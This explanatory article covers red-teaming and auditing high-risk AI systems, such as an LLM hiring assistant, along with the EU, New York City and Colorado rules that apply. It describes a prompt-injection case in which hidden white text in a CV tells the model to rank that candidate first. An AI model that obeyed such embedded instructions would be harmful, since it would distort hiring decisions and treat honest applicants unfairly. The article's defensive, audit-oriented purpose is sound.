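# Red-teaming and auditing high-risk AI systems in companies: scope, independence and acting on findings

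## What red-team exercises and audits are, and who does them in a company

Employers use AI systems to sort job applicants, lenders use them to judge who will repay, and hospitals use them to decide which patient a nurse should see first. These systems are all *high-risk*, meaning that their failure can seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood, though legal definitions vary. The organisation that supplies such a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is its *deployer*. A bank that writes its own credit-scoring software is both. Companies can use red-teaming and auditing to find problems with a system, preferably before anyone is harmed. Red-teamers attack the system, while auditors check it against requirements.

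The difference is easier to see with a hypothetical employer that receives 40,000 job applications a year. It has bought an assistant, built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), that reads every application and ranks the candidates. Recruiters read only the top of the list. If they read the top tenth, nobody reads the other 36,000 applications each year, and recruiters see no sign of a mistake that pushes a good candidate down the list.

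### Attacking the system

A *red-team exercise* is a time-limited attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, by people or software tools acting as adversaries or difficult users. Against the hiring assistant, a red team might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank this candidate first. It might also submit the same CV under two names, or with and without a two-year gap for illness, and compare the rankings. The testers choose new tests based on earlier results rather than following a complete list. If the hidden line fails, they reword it, and if the gap for illness lowers the candidate's ranking by forty places, they try a gap for parental leave.

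The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this freedom to adapt as the main advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers score their models. But it also means that the findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of testing they run and which tools the model can use, so two teams may report different things about the same system. A report that lists no flaws does not show that the risk is low, because the team may have missed some.

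*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also used red for the Soviet side in its Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

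When the term "red-teaming" moved from computer security to AI, its target narrowed from a whole organisation to a single system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both senses in its glossary. A *red team exercise*, the computer security term, is a simulated attack, under realistic conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming* is a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developers.

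Majumdar and colleagues think it is a mistake for red teams to examine only the model. They want red teams to question everything around it too, starting with whether the task needs AI at all, and to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will be used. Their criticism is aimed at developers of generative AI, but it arguably applies more strongly to companies that buy their AI. An employer that uses a language model to rank job applicants can do little about the model itself, but it can change what the model ranks and how far down the list its recruiters read.

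People still use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises applying the term to every kind of AI testing, when red-teaming is one phase of a longer process. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned international specification for red-teaming AI systems, may provide a common definition, but the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as work in progress in August 2026.

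### Checking against criteria

An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The *criteria* are the laws, standards, policies or claims against which the auditor judges. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general international guidance on the subject, the auditor collects evidence that someone else could verify, compares it with the criteria, records the result of each comparison as a finding, and weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion. These findings include good results as well as bad ones. In work on AI systems that need fixing, a *finding* means only a documented failure or gap, with evidence and a severity rating. Red teams also produce findings of this kind.

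An auditor of the hiring assistant might use the criterion that women should reach the top of the list at nearly the same rate as men. The auditor would count both groups over a year and report whether the employer met the criterion. Another criterion might be the employer's own policy that a recruiter reviews a sample of low-ranked applications each month. To check this, the auditor would need only the records of the reviews, not access to the assistant.

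The criteria also limit what an audit can find. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that an audit compares a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations and does not always leave room for open-ended thinking about the consequences of using it. If no criterion covers hidden text in CVs, an auditor can pass the hiring assistant even while applicants are using such text to manipulate its results. A red team might well find this, but its report would not establish whether the assistant complies with the law.

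An audit can also include red-teaming. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, a firm that audits advanced AI, lists red-teaming among the things auditors do, for instance to test whether users can talk a system out of its safeguards. The firm had the most capable models in mind, but auditors can use red-teaming on other systems too. An auditor of the hiring assistant could take "resists manipulation by applicants" as a criterion and commission a red team to gather the evidence.

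Auditing has its roots in finance and in the inspection of things that can injure people. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields including financial services, environmental protection, transport and healthcare, and found that nearly all of them use specific standards. For example, auditors use a federal standard to check whether a farm's produce qualifies as organic. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, and private bodies check children's toys. Some of these older systems already cover AI, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that contain it.

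### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. A *first-party* audit is one a company does on itself. A *second-party* audit is done by or for a customer or contract partner. A *third-party* audit is done by an outside body engaged to give an independent judgment, and ISO includes certification and audits by regulators in this group. The same labels fit red-team exercises.

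Raji and colleagues give AI examples of each. A company's own AI ethics team does first-party work, and a city that tests facial-recognition software for bias before buying it does second-party work. In their third-party example, Facebook commissioned the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Journalists and academics have exposed some of the worst failures of AI systems, but by convention their investigations don't count as audits because nobody commissioned them.

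People disagree about what to call an audit that the audited company pays for. If the hiring employer pays a consultancy to examine the assistant, some would call this a third-party audit because the consultants are outsiders. But ISO's definition of a first-party audit includes work done on the organisation's behalf, and Raji and colleagues note that others would refuse to call such an audit external because of who pays for it. They advise looking at the arrangement itself rather than the label. They mention the consultancy ORCAA, which audited a product of the hiring-software company HireVue. HireVue was involved in how the results were made public, and conflicting accounts of them followed.

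### Three lines inside the company

Companies usually describe who checks whom with the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains and reissued in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current version. The first line is the managers and operating staff who own a risk and handle it day to day. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines everyone else's work, reports to the board and takes no management decisions.

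*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies this to a company that provides AI, where the department that develops and operates the system is the first line and the risk-management department is the second. But at a deployer, the first line includes the people who rely on the system's output. For the hiring employer, that means the recruitment department and the IT staff who run the assistant.

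ISO uses "internal audit" for any first-party audit, but in the three lines model the term means a particular department, as Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. A review of the hiring assistant by the recruitment department would be first-party work, but not internal audit in this second sense. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, date the discipline to the 1930s and say a company may outsource some or all of it, so the third line may include outsiders.

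The three-lines model has no fixed place for a red team. The team usually sits in the first or second line, close to the product or to the security staff. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The in-house interviewees included engineers and product managers, and others worked for specialist red-teaming firms or at universities. More than half of the interviewees had been doing this work for less than a year. Most tested text and image generators, so the interviews give little idea of how many ordinary deployers have a red team. A company without a red team can hire one. Schuett suggests that internal audit could do this, before or after launch, to check whether the other two lines had missed anything. The red team would then report to people with no stake in the launch date.

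The three lines model is common, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 88% did. Critics say that it gives false comfort because nobody is really responsible when several people are in charge, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett also found no public sign, in 2022, that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it. A bank or a manufacturer that buys an AI system may therefore have better-organised checks than the company that trained it, although smaller deployers often have no internal audit department, and the IIA says that not every organisation must have one.

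### Who can see what

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes between developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised systems, deployers, users and "affected stakeholders". In the example, an AI company trained the language model, and a software vendor added instructions and ranking code to make the hiring assistant, which it sold to the employer. The employer deploys it, recruiters use it, and applicants are the people it affects.

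A deployer in this position often cannot inspect the system it has bought. The text of each application goes to the developer's servers, which send back an answer. The developer keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), its training data and most of its internal test results private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to keep attackers from studying the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading developers, describes the way those companies build and test their systems as largely opaque to outsiders. The vendor rents the model and can see little more of it than the employer can, and it keeps its own instructions and code from the employer. Open access would only partly help, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers why one candidate outranked another.

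*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes from this that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems right for questions such as whether the developer tested the model for bias, or whether next month's update will behave like this month's version, because the employer cannot answer them from its own records. It seems too strong for questions about what the assistant did to last year's applicants, because the employer has that information on file whether or not anyone has audited the model.

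Under ordinary terms of sale, the people who could test the hiring assistant would see roughly this:

| Who tests | Kind of party | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and IT staff (first line) | First | Applications, rankings, interviews, hires | The vendor's instructions and code; how good the unread candidates were |
| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | First | The contract, complaints, records they request | Whatever the first line does not pass on |
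| Internal audit (third line) | First | Records from every department of the employer | The inside of the product, unless the contract allows it |
| The employer, or a firm acting for it, checking the vendor | Second | What the vendor agreed in the contract to show | The language model |
| The vendor, testing its own product | First | Its instructions, code and logs | The model's weights; how the people hired turned out |
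| The model's developer, testing its own model | First | Weights, training data, its own test results | What the employer does with the ranking |
| An outside body engaged for an independent judgment | Third | What the employer and the vendor open to it | Everything else |

An auditor who compares how often women and men reach the top of the list needs only the employer's files, if they record applicants' sex. A red team needs even less access, since it can submit invented CVs through the web form that applicants use. It could then find that a career gap lowers a candidate's ranking by forty places, but not whether the vendor's instructions or the language model caused the drop. The employer would need to know the cause to ask the right company for a fix.

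## Finding out which tests and audits are required

Which checks a company must carry out depends on where it operates, what its system decides, and whether the company is the provider or the deployer. In December 2026, the employer with the hiring assistant has one audit duty if it recruits in New York City, a yearly bias check by an outside auditor. Colorado's new AI law, which starts in January 2027, requires notices and records rather than audits. Under the European Union's rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027, the vendor does most of the checking.

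### The EU's high-risk categories

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market or if people use their systems' output in the EU, according to the law firm Cooley. An American vendor whose assistant ranks applicants for a job in Paris therefore has to comply.

Most of the Act's testing duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the hiring assistant. The essential services entry includes systems that score people's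 creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or triage emergency patients.

A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk despite appearing on this list, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the provider must document this judgement before selling the system and enter it in an EU database. The hiring assistant's provider could hardly make this argument, because under the Act a system that profiles people always stays high-risk, and ranking applicants by their likely performance at work is profiling.

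The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside assessor. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this category. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component just because it is part of a regulated product. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety.

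### What EU providers must test, and who checks them

The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also examine its data for bias and make the system resistant to outsiders who try to alter its output. Hiding a line of white text in a CV is one such attempt, so the vendor of the hiring assistant would need some evidence that such tricks fail.

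The Act does not require this evidence to come from a red-team exercise. It requires adversarial testing by name only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The developer of the language model may therefore have to do adversarial testing, though its tests may not involve CVs at all, while the vendor that builds a hiring product on the model can choose its own test method.

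The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. These must specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. The Act sets no fixed interval for the tests. The procedures must also cover corrective action and reporting serious incidents.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must establish that it meets the requirements, a step the Act calls *conformity assessment*. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including hiring, lending and emergency triage, the provider does this itself, as a first-party audit. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and authorities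 can demand it. The public can look up the system's entry in the EU database, but applicants have no right to the test results.

Some systems need a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need one. Their providers may assess the systems themselves if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the documentation, issue a certificate that lasts at most four years, and return for periodic audits. AI in a regulated product goes through the product's existing procedure, so the notified body that examines a medical device also examines the AI inside it. In every case, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

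A buyer could easily misread the CE mark. On a diagnostic device, it can mean that an outside assessor has examined the product, but on the hiring assistant it would mean only that the vendor has examined its own work and signed off on it. An employer that wants an independent judgment would have to ask for one in the contract.

The employer's own duties are lighter, and none amounts to an audit. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell staff and applicants that it uses the system. Lenders that score individuals must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and send the result to the supervising authority. Most private employers don't have this duty. But an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs has created a high-risk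 system, and the Act then treats the employer as the provider, which must do all the testing required of that role.

The Omnibus also made it easier for deployers to look for bias. Checking whether the assistant disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, and the amended version extends this permission to deployers. They may use such data only where strictly necessary, after considering whether artificial or less sensitive data would do. Orrick stresses that the change creates no obligation to look for bias.

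### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the Omnibus postponed both dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

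The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow, and of the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were available. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Companies can now plan for a known deadline, but the standards may not be ready by then.

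Systems put on the market before the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. According to Cooley, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling the same version afterwards. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems used by private employers.

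For a product built on a language model, how long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The vendor of the hiring assistant might replace the underlying model every few months while keeping the product's name and screens. Since the model does the ranking, replacing it looks like a change of design, which would soon end the exemption. A vendor could argue that the product still does the same job, and the wording of the Act does not settle the matter. An employer that buys in 2027 should find out which view its vendor takes, because if replacing the model doesn't count as a significant change, nobody may ever have to assess the assistant under the Act.

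### New York City's yearly bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is much narrower than the EU Act. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers jobs done at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office.

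Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The tool doesn't have to make the final hiring decision. The hiring assistant seems to be covered, because its ranking alone determines which applications recruiters read. If recruiters instead read every application and treated the ranking as one of several equally weighted factors, it could fall outside the law.

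The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and compare every rate with that of the group selected most often. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The audit need not cover age, disability or manipulation by applicants. The data should come from real use of the tool, by this employer or by several employers together. The auditor may use test data only if there is too little real data.

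The rule defines an *independent auditor* as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. This list is shorter than the one in the EU's Digital Services Act for auditors of the largest online platforms. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit took place.

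The employer must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, and the rates for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The public therefore sees more than under the EU Act. But the law sets no pass mark, and the department confirms in its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an employer does not have to act on a bad result under this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published numbers could help someone sue under them.

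### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

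The study does not establish how many of the 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report where the students did not find it. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law, which is the situation the study's title refers to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

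The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates and from well-known internship providers. These tend to be large firms with professional jobs, so the figures may not apply to employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

Some employers may have paid for an audit and then not published it, according to auditors interviewed for a companion study. The fine for a breach is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more. The published reports are consistent with employers withholding poor results. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, the level at which US agencies usually start to suspect discrimination, but the auditors interviewed believed that many tools on the market fall below it.

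A later, larger collection makes this look less clear-cut. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, but it means quite a few employers and vendors published unflattering numbers. Employers with the worst results may still not have published them.

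Gerchick and colleagues also checked whether employers repeated the audit each year. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool. Poor reporting is easier to establish, because the law requires employers to publish the date they first used the tool, and the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits.

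### How the city enforces the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, with better access than the researchers had. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

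Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They also report that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies as having published an audit, so the Comptroller found these problems among companies that had at least tried to comply. The count does not cover companies that published no audit, which are harder to check and perhaps more likely to be in breach.

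The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would have limited value, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to call.

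*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. In its reply, the city defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources rather than limited powers, which supports the Comptroller's conclusion.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely, and have the tools demonstrated. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report these refusals, work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Reporting the refusals is unlikely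 to help the company, since they point to weaker enforcement.

Enforcement may be changing, though. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. But most of the activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions, so employers can infer a higher risk of inspection but not yet a campaign against missing bias audits.

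### Colorado drops its yearly assessments

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care and to carry out yearly impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement law, SB 26-189, includes neither duty.

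Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists its main requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

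A company that prepared for the 2024 law may now have an assessment procedure that Colorado no longer requires. Scrapping it would be unwise. Human review will catch some mistakes, but a person looking at a single rejected application cannot see that the assistant ranks women lower on average.

### US federal agencies and banks

The US government's testing rules for its own use of AI come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

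Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. The agency continues to monitor the system after launch. Buyers often cannot inspect the model they buy, so under the memorandum an agency without access can query the model and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. A private employer does not have to follow these rules but could use the same methods on the hiring assistant.

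US banks have been checking models for longer. From 2011 their main reference was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on *model risk*, the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. It asked banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers and reviewed at least once a year. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Two other federal bank regulators issued the same guidance, including the OCC in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

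The new guidance still covers validation, including checking whether a model's design makes sense and comparing its predictions with what later happened. How much a bank should do depends on its size and the model's importance, and the regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they still can if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. Validation reports go to the bank's management and its supervisors, and customers do not see them.

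The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to score loan applicants, but not a language model that reads the applications, even though outsiders know much less about how the language model reaches its answers. The regulators have said they plan to ask for information on banks' use of the excluded kinds of AI. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank would do well to validate these systems, since laws against discrimination in lending apply whichever kind of model it uses.

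### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

When asked about testing, a vendor may present a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023. The standard sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have senior management review the results.

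An outside certification body checks this, normally with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in the years between. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. Customers see the certificate, but the detailed audit report usually stays with the company.

A certificate shows that the management system met the standard when the auditors looked, not that any given model is safe or fair. The auditors might confirm that the hiring vendor has a procedure for testing for bias, and look at a sample of its records, without submitting a CV to the assistant. If the procedure sets a lenient threshold, the assistant can pass and still treat some applicants badly. The vendor also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be one office or product line. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody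 at the vendor is responsible for testing, and a customer can ask that person for the results. It does not replace the New York audit or the EU's conformity assessment.

### The duties applied to the hiring assistant

Suppose the employer is a private company that recruits in New York City, Colorado and the EU, and buys the assistant from an outside vendor. Its position in December 2026 would be as follows:

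| Rule | Does it apply? | What someone must check | Who checks, and how often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of the vendor | From 2 December 2027; for a version already on sale, only after a significant design change | Risks, bias in the data, accuracy, resistance to manipulation, quality management | The vendor itself, before sale and after each substantial modification; other tests at intervals it sets | Authorities on request; the public sees a database entry |
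| EU AI Act, duties of the employer | Same as for the vendor | Whether the assistant works as the instructions describe | Competent staff, throughout its use | Mainly the employer; applicants learn only that it uses the system |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for jobs tied to an office in the city | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor, every year | Everyone, through a summary on the employer's website |
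| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it | No audit; the law requires notices, records and human review | The employer and the vendor, each for its own duties | Applicants receive notices; the attorney general enforces |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No, it covers only federal agencies | Performance in realistic tests, effects on people | The agency, before use and then through monitoring | Mainly agency officials |
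| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No; even at a bank, it would exclude an assistant built on generative AI | Soundness of the model's design, accuracy of its predictions | The bank, as often as the risk warrants | Bank management and supervisors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the vendor or employer chooses it, or a contract demands it | Whether the management system meets the standard | A certification body, usually every year | Customers see the certificate, rarely the report |

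## Setting the scope

None of these rules gives the employer a full plan for testing its hiring assistant. New York's law prescribes one calculation, and the EU Act lets the vendor choose its own tests. Someone still has to set the *scope*, which means deciding which system to test first, how much of its surroundings to include, which harms and attackers to look for, what counts as a failure, and when to test again.

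A gap in the scope can hide a large problem for years, however well the tests are run. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST regularly tested face-recognition software but did not compare its accuracy across demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had done so in an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

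### Which systems come first

A company can rank only the systems it knows about, so it should start by listing all its AI systems. The list should include tools that only staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point about AI developers, whose models can do harm before any customer uses them. The same applies to employers, because the hiring assistant can harm applicants who never use it.

Suppose the employer's list has four entries: the hiring assistant, a chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday, a program that reads invoices, and one that drafts job adverts. The hiring assistant should come first, because its mistakes affect many people, can lose them a job, and are hard for anyone to notice. An applicant whom it wrongly ranks 30,000th hears only that the job went to someone else. If the chatbot gets someone's holiday wrong, that person will probably notice and ask a colleague,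 and a supplier whose invoice goes missing will complain.

The number of complaints would be a poor guide to setting the scope for the hiring assistant, for the same reason that New York City received so few. Raji and colleagues found that public inspectors, who can't visit everyone, do tend to use complaints or risk estimates to decide where to start.

Legal deadlines can also change the order, because the employer has to get its New York bias audit done every year, whatever else is on the list. The employer could also practise on a harmless system first, but the assistant would go on ranking applicants untested in the meantime. A small trial on the applications for a single job would give the testers the same practice.

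### Where the system ends

"The hiring assistant" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with the vendor's instructions and ranking code. A wider definition adds the job applications and the software that converts PDFs to plain text. A still wider one adds the recruiters who read the top of the ranked list, and the widest adds the employer's procedures, such as its rule on how far down the list to read.

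Each wider scope takes in new ways to fail. The PDF converter might drop the right-hand column of a two-column CV, so the candidate's qualifications never reach the model. Recruiters in a hurry might stop after the first hundred names. The employer might have a policy of reviewing low-ranked applications each month but no one with time to do it.

A narrow boundary makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat, and when something fails, the testers know roughly where to look. They may also lack the access to test anything wider. The argument for a wide boundary is that applicants are affected by the whole arrangement, and parts that work well alone may not work well together.

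*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term *abstraction error* for treating a partial or simplified object of study as enough to judge the whole. Its proposal covers the leading developers, whose risks it traces to their software, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters less to an employer, but its auditors can make the same error just as easily.

Suppose the developer of the language model behind the hiring assistant has the model score thousands of CVs out of 100, finds that men and women both average 60, and reports that it treats the sexes equally. But the men's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points for men and 8 for women. Then 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply, and the recruiters read the top-scoring tenth of the CVs. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth begins at about 71.5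 points, and about 2,500 men and 1,500 women score above that. Women reach the recruiters at 60% of the men's rate, even though the average scores are the same.

The developer's figures were correct, but the gap appears only when the employer applies its own cut-off to the scores. If the recruiters read the top half instead, there would be no gap.

Testing the model without the rest of the system can also make the system look worse than it is. A red team with direct access to the model might show that hidden white text always lifts a CV to first place. If the vendor's converter removes hidden text before the model sees it, applicants cannot exploit this, but the vendor should still know that the converter is the only protection against the trick.

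The employer can deal with both problems by first testing the whole process, from the web form to the list of people invited to interview, and then testing the parts to find the cause of any failures. This costs more than testing the model alone, but otherwise the employer would have to guess how the parts combine.

### Which harms, users and adversaries count

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts the risks of advanced AI into four groups, all of which apply to hiring. Intentional misuse would include the hidden text, and unintended behaviour would include marking people down for a career gap. A failure of information security could expose thousands of CVs. The fourth group, harmful social effects, is harder to test for. If many employers buy the same assistant, one person may get the same unfair rejection from all of them, and no single employer's records would show the pattern.

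Any such list will be incomplete. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. An employer faces smaller dangers but can also fail to look for unknown ones. It could reserve, say, a fifth of the red team's time for anything the testers find suspicious, whether or not it is on the list.

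Which harms are chosen also depends on who chooses them. Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers, and that people affected by a system without using it get less attention. Their example is policing software, whose makers naturally listen more to the police than to the neighbourhoods being policed. The hiring vendor's customers are employers, who may care most about saving time. Before settling the scope, the employer could ask a disability organisation, a trade union and some recent applicants what they would want tested. A blind applicant might point out that screen-reader-friendly CVs often have an unusual layout.

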